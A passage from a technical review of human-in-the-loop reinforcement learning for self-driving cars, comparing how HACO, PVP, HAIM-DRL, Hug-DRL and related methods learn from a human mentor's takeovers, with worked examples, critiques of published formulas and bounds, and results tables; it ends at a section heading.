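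HACO counters this with its takeover cost, $C(s,a_n)$, which is zero after the first step of a takeover. A separate value function estimates the takeover costs still to come:

$$Q^{int}(s_t,a_t)=C(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q^{int}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr].$$

The policy then maximises the proxy value plus the entropy bonus, minus the expected takeover cost:

$$\max_{\pi_n}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\;a_n\sim\pi_n(\cdot\mid s)}\bigl[Q(s,a_n)-\alpha\log\pi_n(a_n\mid s)-Q^{int}(s,a_n)\bigr],$$

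where $\mathcal{B}$ is the replay buffer. A drift towards the verge may still have a high proxy value because the mentor drives well afterwards, but the takeover that it causes now counts against it.

Li and colleagues tested the method without this last term. The policy drove straight towards the road boundary and had a success rate of 0.00, against 0.83 for the full method. During training, the mentor had intervened every time the policy did this, but the test had no mentor, so the car left the road. This ablation (a test in which one part of a method is removed) rests on one training run with one participant. Even so, chance would be unlikely to produce such a complete failure in the way the theory predicts.

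### The takeover cost

The cost depends on the angle between the two actions, with each action treated as an arrow that has steering as its first coordinate and throttle as its second:

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cost is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

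Suppose that positive steering means left and that negative throttle means braking. The learner is heading for a cone and proposes $(0.1,\,0.8)$, which is a slight turn to the left with strong acceleration. The mentor takes over with $(0.4,\,-0.6)$, turning further left and braking. Then

$$a_n^{\top}a_h=0.1\times0.4+0.8\times(-0.6)=-0.44.$$

The arrows have lengths of about 0.81 and 0.72, so the cosine is about −0.76 and the cost is about 1.76. If the learner had proposed $(0.3,\,-0.5)$ instead, the cosine would have been about 0.999 and the cost about 0.001.

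The very low second figure is useful because people react late. A mentor may see the car accelerate towards the cone and take over half a second later, when the learner has already begun to brake and turn away. A fixed penalty per takeover would penalize the learner fully for this correct action, while the cosine cost adds almost no penalty. However, the earlier acceleration is not directly penalized either, because HACO assigns the cost to the step at which the takeover began.

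Li and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty of 1. In the test, the car never left its starting point, so its success rate was again 0.00. They blame mistimed takeovers, which left the car unable to learn to drive correctly. Standing still may also have minimised the penalty, because a stationary car creates few emergencies for the mentor to handle. This ablation, too, was a single run.

The cosine's weakness is that it ignores the size of an action. If a lorry has stopped ahead and the learner brakes with $(0,\,-0.1)$ while the mentor brakes with $(0,\,-1)$, the two actions point the same way and the takeover's penalty is zero, yet the difference in braking may decide whether the car hits the lorry. The gap term still ranks full braking above light braking, so the policy receives some correction, but the takeover adds no penalty to $Q^{int}$, the part of HACO meant to discourage takeovers.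 With tiny corrections, the penalty can be too large. If the learner steers at $(0.02,\,0)$ and the mentor at $(-0.02,\,0)$, the penalty is the maximum of 2, although a passenger would hardly notice the difference.

### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, a paper they first presented in 2023, replace the open-ended gap with fixed labels. Their method, PVP, trains the critic to give the mentor's action a value of +1 and the rejected action a value of −1 by minimising

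$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a_h)-1\bigr)^2+\bigl(Q(s,a_n)+1\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

over the steps of a takeover. Multiplied out, the expression in brackets becomes

$$Q(s,a_h)^2+Q(s,a_n)^2+2+2\bigl(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr).$$

The last part is twice HACO's gap term. PVP adds the two squares, which penalise large values in either direction. HACO's gap term pulls on the two values with the same force however far apart they already are. Nothing in HACO's loss opposes this pull on the rejected action's value, because the second term applies only to actions the car executed. In PVP, the pull weakens as a value approaches its label and reverses if the value overshoots.

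A second loss spreads the labels to states without a takeover. It uses temporal-difference learning, as HACO's second term does. The target is

$$y=\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a'),$$

again with no reward. Suppose the best action at the start of a takeover has a value of 1. With a discount of 0.99, the step that led there gets a target of 0.99, and a step ten earlier gets about 0.90. When Peng and colleagues switched this loss off in MetaDrive, the success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.22, so most of what the policy learned depended on carrying values beyond the corrected steps.

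Peng and colleagues explain why treating +1 and −1 as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't work. Training the critic on a reward requires the next state, which is unknown for the rejected action because the car didn't take it, so only the +1 for human driving can be used. A learner that provokes a takeover at every step then receives +1 each time, for a total of $1/(1-0.99)=100$ with a discount of 0.99. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing useful however much the human helped.

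With fixed labels, ten human steps in a row are worth no more than one, and the action that provoked the takeover is worth −1. PVP has no takeover cost. In principle, the policy should still have some incentive to provoke takeovers, because states near an earlier takeover have higher values than states far from one, even if the human only drove there to prevent a crash. Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two trips themselves, which probably reduces this problem because it puts labels on ordinary stretches of road as well as on emergencies.

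How often the algorithm trains on human steps matters almost as much as the labels. As the learner improves, takeovers become rare, and the learner's own steps far outnumber the human ones in the buffer. Some policies lost the ability to pull away at the start of a trip, although the mentor had demonstrated it several times, because pulling away takes only a moment and leaves few records. PVP therefore draws half of each training batch from human steps and half from the learner's own, much as IWR does. Without this balance, the success rate in CARLA was 0.33 instead of 0.73.

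The other choice was to make the learner's policy deterministic, so that it always proposes the same action in the same state. Participants found a random policy tiring to supervise, since the car wobbled and sometimes veered towards the roadside before they could respond. A version of PVP with a random policy succeeded in only 20 per cent of CARLA trips, and its mentor drove for 12,300 steps, compared with 6,600 for the deterministic version. But determinism doesn't improve every method, since removing randomness from HACO lowered its success rate in the same simulator from 40 to 20 per cent.

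### PVP with live mentors

Five students aged 20 to 30 supplied every takeover in these experiments. All had a driving licence and experience of video games, and each completed at least ten successful trips on every device and in every environment before the main experiment. Because human time was scarce, Peng and colleagues ran most of the comparison methods and ablations only once. They also tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best, which tends to make every method look somewhat better than it is, particularly one whose results vary a lot.

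In MetaDrive, with the mentor using a keyboard, PVP reached its destination in 86 per cent of test trips after 40,000 steps, of which the mentor drove 14,600. IWR reached its destination in 47 per cent of trips and HG-DAgger in 5 per cent, although both used more than 35,000 steps of human driving. TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm underlying this version of PVP, reached 70 per cent after a million steps with the simulator's reward. In the one run that added this reward to PVP, the success rate was lower, at 76 per cent.

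Peng and colleagues also compared PVP with HACO on three control devices, again with 40,000 steps of training each.

| Device | HACO: steps the mentor drove | HACO: success rate | PVP: steps the mentor drove | PVP: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 21,200 | 0.36 | 10,300 | 0.81 |
| Gamepad | 28,400 | 0.00 | 7,400 | 0.92 |
| Keyboard | 19,200 | 0.14 | 14,600 | 0.86 |

The gamepad result supports the argument for fixed labels. People tend to push a thumbstick as far as it will go, so the mentor's recorded actions are often extreme, and HACO's gap term raises the values of those actions without limit. A steering wheel produces fewer extreme actions. On a straight road in CARLA, where the steering should stay near zero, HACO's steering became more erratic as training went on, while PVP learned to hold the lane.

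The wheel result is harder to interpret. HACO's original paper reports a success rate of 0.83 with a steering wheel after 30,000 steps, more than twice the figure in the table. The two studies share three authors and use the same kind of test, but had different participants and trained HACO with different settings. Peng and colleagues list a learning rate three times as high and batches an eighth of the size. HACO may be sensitive to such choices, which would be a reason to prefer PVP. It may also have been poorly tuned the second time. The table therefore can't show how large PVP's advantage would be over HACO at its best.

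In CARLA, Peng and colleagues replaced only PVP's fixed labels with the unbounded gap from conservative Q-learning, and the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The proxy values became much larger, and the values of executed actions were hard to distinguish from those of the learner's proposals. This variant was run once, while standard PVP was run several times. But because only the loss changed, the result is better evidence for fixed labels than the comparison between devices.

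In the main CARLA comparison, PVP trained for 24,000 steps in less than half an hour, and the mentor drove for 6,600 of those steps. It completed 92 per cent of the route on average and reached its destination in 73 per cent of trips. IWR reached the destination in 60 per cent of trips, HG-DAgger in 47 and HACO in 40. TD3 and PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, never reached it, even after a million steps with a reward. Routes changed from trip to trip, but training and testing both took place in Town 1, so the comparison did not test whether the policy could drive in another town.

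The most striking saving in human time came in Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial video game with a large simulated city. Peng and colleagues trained the learner by keyboard in two scenes with straight roads, turns and medium traffic, and tested it in a third. PVP solved the task after 20,000 steps in a 16-minute session. The mentor drove for about 1,200 of those steps, or 40 seconds at the game's 30 steps a second, but had to watch for the whole session. TD3, which learned from a reward, needed 300,000 steps to perform similarly. With only one test scene, it isn't clear how far the skill extends.

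The participants also rated four methods from 1 to 5. Average ratings for how far the car behaved as they intended were 4.8 for PVP, 4.0 for IWR, and 3.0 for both HACO and HG-DAgger. On stress, where a higher score means less stress, PVP scored 4.7, IWR 4.5, HG-DAgger 3.2 and HACO 2.3. Peng and colleagues randomised the order of the sessions so that practice wouldn't favour one method. Five people are too few to separate PVP from IWR on stress, but HACO's low score fits the complaints about cars that wobble.

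### Ordering actions without a value function

The ordering can also train the policy directly. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use the loss

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi_n(a_h\mid s)-\beta\log\pi_n(a_n\mid s)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

which is small when the policy favours the mentor's action over the rejected one. If the policy gives $a_h$ a probability density of 0.2 and $a_n$ one of 0.6, and $\beta$ is 1, then $\sigma$ equals $0.2/(0.2+0.6)=0.25$ and the loss is about 1.39. Training reduces it by moving probability from $a_n$ to $a_h$. A second term makes the policy imitate the mentor's actions.

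A method without a critic has no values that the policy could exploit or that could grow without limit. It also has no temporal-difference learning to carry a correction to other states. To compensate, Cai and colleagues predict where the car would have gone without the takeover and apply the same ordering to the predicted states. Their method learned faster than PVP in the three environments where they compared the two. However, it needs a model that can predict the car's path, and it assumes that the mentor's correction would still be right a few steps later.

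### Learning a spread of values

PVP's critic gives each action a single value, so it can't distinguish an action on which the evidence conflicts from one on which there is hardly any. Suppose a mentor slows down behind a cyclist, and later takes over from a learner that is slowing down in much the same place. Slowing down there now has one label of +1 and one of −1, and the single value that best fits both is 0. An action on an empty road, hundreds of steps from any takeover, also has a value close to 0.

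Distributional methods learn a range of possible values instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, and the closely related *From Learning to Mastery* represent the value of each action by a bell curve with mean $Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The labels are still +1 and −1. For a human action, training minimises, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\bigl(1-Q(s,a_h)\bigr)^2}{2\,\sigma(s,a_h)^2}+\log\sigma(s,a_h),$$

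and for a rejected action the same expression with −1 in place of 1. A wide curve makes errors cheaper but increases the logarithm, so the best $\sigma$ equals the typical size of the error. In the example of the cyclist, the mean settles at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. When the labels agree, the curve narrows around one of them. As in PVP, temporal-difference learning then carries the values to states without a takeover, except that each target is now a random draw from the next step's curve.

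In *From Learning to Mastery*, the spread $\sigma$ affects the driving only through its effect on how the mean is learned. The policy update uses only the mean and the entropy bonus, so it treats two actions with the same mean equally, even if one is more uncertain. The training loss divides each squared error by $\sigma^2$, so an error counts four times as much where $\sigma$ is 0.5 as where it is 1. A new label therefore changes the mean less in situations where the mentor has been inconsistent.

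In MetaDrive, with live mentors and three runs per method, the distributional version reached its destination in 83 per cent of test trips, against 80 per cent for PVP, a difference well within the variation between runs. The difference in safety violations was larger, at 0.31 per trip against 0.65. Li, Wang and colleagues report the same averages and standard deviations for their distributional method, so the two papers evidently describe one experiment and don't confirm each other. For PVP, however, Li, Wang and colleagues report 0.898 violations, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The original PVP paper gives the same two numbers for a test on different scenes, which suggests that they were taken from that test, so the comparison in *From Learning to Mastery* is safer to use.

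Even this comparison can't show that the spread caused the improvement. PVP ran on TD3 with a deterministic policy, while the distributional version runs on a different algorithm, with a random policy and an entropy bonus. Any of these differences could have affected the number of collisions. The random policy's success is also odd, because a random policy failed badly in Peng and colleagues' CARLA ablation. The bell curves may have made the policy steadier, or randomness may do less harm in MetaDrive, where the policy receives distances instead of images.

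Li, Wang and colleagues use a spread to decide who drives, but it comes from a second critic that learns from the simulator's reward. That critic compares the policy taught by the mentor with one that has since improved by itself.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the spread to choose each action while a robot arm is learning. They were concerned that operators time their interventions inconsistently. When two operators watched recordings of failures five times each and marked when they would intervene, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. GAINS describes each action's possible outcomes by quantiles, which are values at fixed ranks from worst to best. The policy proposes several actions, and the software averages the lowest quantiles of each and executes the action with the highest average.

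The cautious rule can change how a car overtakes a cyclist. Suppose passing close has five equally likely outcomes worth −1, 4, 6, 8 and 8, and passing wide has five worth 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Passing close has the better mean, 5.0 against 4.2. But its two worst outcomes average 1.5, against 3.5 for passing wide, so a car following the cautious rule passes wide.

Zhang and colleagues report a success rate 22 per cent higher than that of RLIF, an earlier method that also learns from whether a human intervenes but gives each action a single value. Their system still uses rewards, with +10 for completing the task and −1 for the step just before an intervention. The completion reward gives the arm an incentive to act. Without one, a car that rated every action by its worst outcomes might well wait at a junction for as long as the mentor allowed.

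## The human-as-mentor framework and its penalty for disturbing traffic

A mentor who brakes hard to rescue the learner's car also teaches the learner to brake hard. The mentors in Li and colleagues' HACO experiments usually slowed the car to get it out of danger, and the resulting policies drove slowly and often gave way at intersections. HACO's objective has no term for the drivers behind, who must brake whenever the car does.

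HAIM-DRL, short for human as AI mentor-based deep reinforcement learning, adds a penalty for disturbing traffic. Huang, Sheng and colleagues argued in *Human as AI Mentor* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, that robotics researchers mostly study whether a self-driving car avoids collisions and neglect how its evasive moves affect the traffic behind it. Their "X + 1 + N" scenario puts the learner's car (the 1) in front of N human-driven cars, with unexpected hazards (the X), such as a cone or a merging vehicle, on the road ahead. In the experiments N is five, and a formula simulates all five drivers.

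### From the driving school to the algorithm

Huang and colleagues describe three ways in which a student learns to drive. At first the student copies the instructor's demonstrations. Then the student drives while the instructor watches and grabs the wheel if necessary. Later, on the open road, the student learns from other drivers, for example when someone honks after a sudden stop.

The algorithm has no separate demonstration stage, so all the human driving it learns from comes from takeovers, which Huang and colleagues call explicit intervention. Nearly all of this part comes from HACO, including the loss that ranks the mentor's action above the learner's, the entropy bonus and the cosine takeover cost. The printed loss differs from HACO's only by a factor of ½ in front of one value. Taken literally, that factor would nearly double the values with every step back from a takeover, so it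 is probably a misprint.

Huang and colleagues also repeated HACO's three ablations with a live participant and got almost the same numbers. The success rate with rare, long takeovers matches to three decimal places. Two single runs with human mentors would be very unlikely to agree this exactly by chance, so it is safer not to count these ablations as independent confirmation.

Huang and colleagues call the new part, which corresponds to the honking driver, implicit intervention. The name is misleading because nobody intervenes. The software predicts how much the learner's action will slow the cars behind it and adds a penalty, even if the mentor was content with the action.

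### Predicting what happens behind the car

The prediction uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula that Treiber and colleagues published in 2000. It gives a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed $v$, the speed $v_{lead}$ of the car in front and the gap $d$ between them. In its usual form,

$$\dot v=a_{max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2\right],\qquad d^*=d_0+v\tau+\frac{v\,(v-v_{lead})}{2\sqrt{a_{max}\,b}}.$$

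The driver accelerates towards a preferred speed $v_0$, but accelerates less or brakes when the gap to the car in front is small compared with the desired gap $d^*$. Huang and colleagues set $v_0$ to 15 m/s, the minimum gap $d_0$ to 5 metres, the time gap $\tau$ to one second, and both the maximum acceleration $a_{max}$ and the comfortable braking $b$ to 4 m/s². A driver doing 10 m/s, 20 metres behind a car at the same speed, wants a gap of 15 metres and accelerates at about 1 m/s². If the car in front drops to 5 m/s, the desired gap grows to about 21 metres and the driver brakes at about 1.3 m/s².

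With this model, the software computes the disturbance cost as follows.

1. It averages the current speeds of the five followers.
2. It assumes that the learner's action continues for a time $T$, and uses the model to calculate each follower's speed every tenth of a second.
3. It averages these predicted speeds over the followers and over the whole of $T$.
4. It subtracts the current average from the predicted average to get $\Delta v$.
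5. If the learner's car has just crossed a threshold of hard braking, the cost is $1-e^{-\Delta v}$. Otherwise the cost is zero.

The threshold is set at −5 m/s², a loss of 18 km/h every second, so that light braking and small steering corrections are not penalized. Because the condition depends on the car's acceleration, a mentor's own emergency braking can apparently trigger it too, and the penalty then applies to whatever action the learner was proposing at that moment.

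Huang and colleagues describe $T$ as a short interval but set it to ten seconds. Cars steered by wheel in their version of MetaDrive could go no faster than 40 km/h. At that speed, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in under two seconds, so in the model it is stationary for the other eight. A brief jab at the brake and a full emergency stop therefore lead to much the same prediction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out other lanes and differences between drivers. These errors affect only the size of the penalty during training, since the finished policy drives without the model.

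### What the printed formula rewards

If the followers are predicted to speed up by 1 m/s, then $\Delta v=1$ and the cost is $1-e^{-1}\approx0.63$. If they are predicted to slow down by 1 m/s, the cost is $1-e\approx-1.72$. Because the learner minimises this cost, a negative value acts as a reward. As printed, the formula therefore rewards the learner for slowing the traffic behind it, and the reward grows quickly, to about 147 for a slowdown of 5 m/s.

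This is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues want, and their wording suggests how the mistake arose. They call the predicted speed the followers' "desired" speed, and they want the penalty to rise as the actual speed falls further below it. The formula would work if it used the speed that drivers would choose on an empty road, because followers held 1 m/s below that speed would produce a penalty of 0.63. But it uses the speed they would reach behind the learner's car, which hard braking lowers. Swapping the two speeds would fix the formula. A slowdown of 1 m/s would then produce a penalty of 0.63, and one of 5 m/s would produce 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

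The condition for applying the penalty has a similar problem. It requires an acceleration of at least −5 m/s² now and below −5 m/s² one step earlier. If the car's acceleration goes −2, −7, −7, −3, the condition holds at −3, when the driver is easing off the brake, and not at the first −7. The same inequalities would detect the start of braking, which is what the text describes, if they were applied to deceleration with a threshold of +5 m/s².

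The two errors could partly cancel. When the car comes off the brake, the software projects a mild action forward, the followers may well speed up, and the printed cost is then positive. A value function would carry that cost back to the earlier braking. This would still discourage hard braking, but it would also encourage the learner to stay on the brake a little longer.

Huang and colleagues report positive total costs, of about 10 for HAIM-DRL and 15 for HACO after 20,000 training steps. These totals are consistent with the repaired version, with the printed version and its two errors, and even with a third error, in which the printed average divides by ten seconds instead of about a hundred steps. The predicted speed would then be about ten times too high, and the cost would be close to 1 whenever the condition held. It is therefore unclear from these results which version the software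 ran, and anyone who reuses the method should swap the speeds, correct the average and apply the cost when the braking starts.

### The four-part objective

A value function $Q^{IM}$ adds up the disturbance costs still to come, in the same way that HACO's $Q^{int}$, here written $Q^{EX}$, adds up the takeover costs. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\psi\,\hat Q(s,a_n)-\alpha\log\pi_n(a_n\mid s)-\beta\,Q^{EX}(s,a_n)-\varphi\,Q^{IM}(s,a_n)\Bigr],$$

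where $\hat Q$ is the proxy value learned from takeovers. With $\varphi=0$ and $\psi=\beta=1$, this is HACO's objective.

Raising $\psi$ makes the policy follow the mentor's preferences more closely, and Huang and colleagues recommend doing so where safety matters most. Raising $\alpha$ makes the policy try more varied actions, raising $\beta$ makes it avoid takeovers, and raising $\varphi$ makes it disturb the cars behind it less. Huang and colleagues set $\psi$, $\beta$ and $\varphi$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 10. Their settings also include a target for the entropy. With such a target, the software normally adjusts $\alpha$ during training, so 10 may be only its starting value.

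An example with invented values shows how the weights affect what the policy learns. The learner is catching up with a slow van. It can brake late and hard, with a proxy value of 0.6 and an expected disturbance cost of 0.4, or lift off the accelerator early, with values of 0.5 and 0.05. Both actions have an expected takeover cost of 0.1. Excluding the entropy bonus, late braking scores 0.1 and lifting off scores 0.35, so the policy learns to lift off. Without the disturbance term, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.4, and it would learn to brake late. Late braking also scores higher if $\psi$ rises from 1 to 4, by 1.9 to 1.85, because the mentor's preference then outweighs the disturbance to following traffic.

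The right balance depends on why the car is braking. Stopping hard for a child disturbs traffic as much as stopping hard for a shadow and incurs the same penalty, so only the mentor's takeovers can teach the learner the difference. Huang and colleagues compared $\varphi=1$ with no disturbance term but didn't try values in between, so they can't show how large the penalty could become before the car brakes too gently in an emergency.

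### Disturbance in the tests

One person with seven years of driving experience supervised the learner through three training runs each for HAIM-DRL and HACO. Huang and colleagues then measured a disturbance rate on new MetaDrive roads. Their software counts a disturbance whenever the learner's car crosses the hard-braking threshold, which is nearly the same event that the training penalised. The rate therefore measures how often the car brakes hard and doesn't measure how long the traffic behind it was delayed.

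| Method | Training steps | Disturbance rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a reward | 1,000,000 | 0.015 |
| PPO with a reward | 1,000,000 | 0.021 |
| HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 0.023 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 0.038 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 0.108 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 0.122 |

SAC is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like HACO, adds an entropy bonus. The ablation results give HAIM-DRL's hard-braking rate as 0.023, and the text describes it as around 0.02, so the 0.0023 in the paper's main results must be a misprint. The smaller figure would make HAIM-DRL by far the smoothest of these methods. At 0.023, it braked hard more often than both SAC and PPO, although they needed more than thirty times as much driving to learn. Behavioural cloning also had a low rate, 0.012, because its car hardly moved.

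The rate was about 40 per cent lower than HACO's. With three runs each, and a standard deviation of 0.0083 for HACO, a standard significance test gives a $p$-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. The ablation supports the result, however. When Huang and colleagues removed the disturbance cost from HAIM-DRL, the rate rose to 0.035, close to HACO's, as expected if the cost is the only real difference between the methods. The success rate stayed at 0.85, and safety violations per trip were 0.77 without the cost and 0.76 with it. Gentler braking therefore did not lead to more collisions, at least in that single run.

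HAIM-DRL's policy still drove much less smoothly than its human teacher. The human caused three disturbances in an hour of recorded driving, or 49,000 steps. The human's reported disturbance rate of 0 suggests that the rate is a share of steps. If so, the policy would have caused about 1,100 disturbances in the same number of steps.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one episode for each method. The HACO car stopped three times and briefly braked at more than 10 m/s², about the limit for tyres on dry tarmac. The HAIM-DRL car stopped once, to give way at a roundabout, and arrived sooner. The vehicles following it also slowed less. This comparison is the only direct evidence on the traffic behind the car, and Huang and colleagues chose which episodes to show.

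In CARLA, with training in Town 1 and testing in Town 2, the rates were 0.0137 for HACO and 0.0121 for HAIM-DRL. The difference is in the same direction but much smaller, and the paper gives no measure of its variation.

The HAIM-DRL paper also credits the penalty with reducing the mentor's work, and compares HACO to a student with one teacher and HAIM-DRL to a student with two. After 20,000 steps, the mentor was driving 20 per cent of the time with HAIM-DRL and 30 per cent with HACO. Over all of training, however, the mentor drove 7,759 steps with HAIM-DRL and 8,369 with HACO, each with a standard deviation of more than 450. Three runs are too few to establish a difference of that size. HAIM-DRL's results also come from a single mentor, who may have improved between sessions.

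### How much a mentor's mistakes can cost

The framework assumes a good mentor, which Huang and colleagues define with two numbers. At each step of a takeover, the mentor acts unsafely with probability at most $\epsilon$. The second number, $\kappa$, limits how often the mentor fails to take over when the learner proposes an unsafe action. In practice, they required the mentor to fail no more than once.

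From these assumptions they derive a limit on failures while the mentor is supervising. Let $V$ be the expected number of unsafe steps, with later ones discounted by $\gamma$. They state that

$$V\leq\frac{\epsilon+\kappa}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma K'\epsilon^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$K'$ is the mentor's tolerance, the size of the range of actions the mentor would allow in the most permissive state. Li and colleagues had already published the same bound for HACO, with the same proof. The bound does not depend on the disturbance cost.

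The proof starts with a mentor who drives alone, in which case failures add up to at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. When the learner drives, each step adds at most $\kappa$ for unsafe actions that the mentor misses and at most $\gamma\epsilon K'/(1-\gamma)$ for states in which the mentor might later fail. Summing these contributions over the whole trip gives the published bound, except that its last term should contain $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon^2$. Both papers have $\epsilon$ in the line before the result and $\epsilon^2$ in the result, with no justification for the change.

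The result is nevertheless true, for a simpler reason. At any step, either the mentor is driving and acts unsafely, with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, or the learner is driving and an unsafe action gets past the mentor. If $\kappa$ is the highest probability of that second event, the chance of failure at each step is at most $\epsilon+\kappa$, and so

$$V\leq\frac{\epsilon+\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

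This limit is lower than the published one and doesn't need $K'$, but it does need $\kappa$ to be a probability. The papers formally define $\kappa$ as an area, the size of the set of unsafe actions that the mentor would tolerate. A small area doesn't guarantee a small risk, because a learner that has settled on a narrow range of actions can concentrate most of its choices in a very small area.

Suppose a good mentor acts unsafely in 1 of 10,000 steps and lets an unsafe action through in 1 of 2,000. Suppose a tired mentor acts unsafely in 1 of 1,000 steps and lets an unsafe action through in 1 of 100. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $K'=2$, which is half the combined range of steering and throttle if each runs from −1 to 1, the limits on $V$ are as follows.

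| | Good mentor | Tired mentor |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| $\kappa$ | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Published bound, with $\epsilon^2$ | 0.060 | 1.12 |
| Bound that the proof supports, with $\epsilon$ | 2.04 | 20.9 |
| Simpler bound | 0.060 | 1.10 |

These numbers are hard to picture because a discount of 0.99 gives weight mainly to the next 100 steps, or about ten seconds. Without the discount, the limit from the simpler argument is 0.6 unsafe steps per 1,000 for the good mentor and 11 for the tired one. Over a training run of 30,000 steps, that comes to 18 and 330, and HAIM-DRL's actual total of about 30 safety violations falls between them. Most of the tired mentor's failures come from $\kappa$, so with these figures missed takeovers matter ten times as much as bad driving after a takeover.

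The bound is a weak guarantee because $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ must hold in every state the car could reach. If the learner suddenly swerves towards a barrier, no person can react within a tenth of a second. The unsafe action almost certainly gets through in such a state, so $\kappa$ is close to 1 and the limit on $V$ rises to about 100, the score of a car that fails at every step. Using average values for $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ gives a useful estimate, but not a guarantee.

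The bound also doesn't cover how the car drives without the mentor. Huang and colleagues argue that mentors may differ in when they take over and what they do next, provided they keep to the two limits, just as driving instructors with different styles all keep their students safe. That is reasonable for safety during training, but if one mentor always brakes for a cone and another always steers round it, both can satisfy the assumptions while giving the learner contradictory labels. HAIM-DRL used one experienced driver, which avoided the problem, and Huang and colleagues name learning from a range of drivers as future work. Their later method, PE-RLHF, allows for a mentor whose teaching gets worse.

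## Combining human corrections with a reward function

HAIM-DRL adds a hand-written disturbance cost to a mentor's teaching. Other methods keep a complete reward from the simulator, so the learner gets feedback on every step, including steps that nobody watches.

A learner trained only on takeovers is unlikely to become better than its mentor, which is the main reason to add a reward function. Suppose a mentor always waits behind cyclists and interrupts every attempt to pass one. PVP then gives waiting a value of +1 and overtaking −1, and the learner can't discover later in training that a wide, well-timed overtake would have been safe and quicker. Once the mentor stops intervening, the learner has no new corrections to learn from. Li, Wang and colleagues make this argument for C-HAC, their confidence-guided method, noting that people in unclear situations often slow down behind another vehicle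 when they could pass it. A reward function also takes no human time, so training can continue for a million steps after the mentor has left.

### The dispute over hand-written rewards

The objection to using a reward function is that it may be wrong. The usual evidence is a 2023 analysis by Knox and colleagues, in which many driving rewards failed basic consistency checks. Li, Wang and colleagues cite this analysis but still use a reward.

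A recent example shows how a sensible-looking formula can imply something no driver would accept. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParkingWorld*, train a car to park with a reward that adds 50 points for success and deducts 50 for a collision. Giving up is much cheaper. A car that shuffles about in open space until its 120 steps run out loses 3 points for the timeout and about 18 in time costs. Leaving aside discounting and the smaller terms, an attempt that ends in a collision with probability $p$, and otherwise succeeds, is worth

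$$50(1-p)-50p=50-100p,$$

against −21 for giving up. The attempt scores higher whenever $p$ is below 0.71. Taken as a statement of preferences, this reward favours a manoeuvre that hits something seven times in ten over leaving the space alone.

Yet the finished policy collided in only 4 per cent of simulated trials. A flawed reward harms training when the learner has to choose between options that the reward ranks wrongly, and a car that can park without touching anything seldom has to choose between crashing and giving up. So the finding that many rewards are flawed doesn't show that training on them fails, but it does make a rising reward weak evidence of better driving. Several results below are reported only as reward.

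Adding a reward to human corrections does not always help. PVP did worse with the simulator's reward than without it, though only one run used the reward. The effect depends largely on how an algorithm combines the two signals.

### Hug-DRL's critic and actor

Hug-DRL, whose steering-wheel gate came up earlier, combines them inside TD3. Its reward penalises closeness to the road's edge and to the vehicle in front, abrupt steering, and crashes. The critic learns from whichever action the car executed, by minimising

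$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-Q(s,a))^2\bigr],\qquad y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_i'\bigl(s',\mu'(s')\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the mentor's action during a takeover and the learner's at all other times. $\mu$ is the learner's policy, and the primes on $Q$ and $\mu$ mark slowly updated copies of the networks. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overrate actions.

The actor has two aims. It tries to choose actions that the critic values highly and, on steps that the mentor drove, to choose what the mentor chose:

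$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-Q\bigl(s,\mu(s)\bigr)+I(s)\,\omega\,\bigl(a_h-\mu(s)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Wu and colleagues let the weight $\omega$ change during training. For one step it is

$$\omega=\lambda^k\Bigl(\max\bigl\{e^{\,Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,\mu(s))},\,1\bigr\}-1\Bigr),$$

where $k$ is the number of the episode and $\lambda$ is slightly less than 1. If the critic values the mentor's action at 0.8 and the learner's at 0.3, the part in brackets is $e^{0.5}-1\approx0.65$. With $\lambda=0.99$, the weight is about 0.65 at the start of training and 0.24 by episode 100. If the critic values the mentor's action below the learner's, the weight is zero and the actor ignores the mentor on that step.

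This filter is meant to protect the learner from clumsy corrections, but it relies on the critic's estimates to identify them. Early in training, $\lambda^k$ is highest and the critic has trained on very little data, so the human's influence depends most on the critic's estimates when they are least accurate. *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the estimates of several critics, and also uses the comparison to decide which stored steps to train on more often. It reports a 14 per cent gain in performance over an earlier human-guided method.

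### Three uses of one takeover

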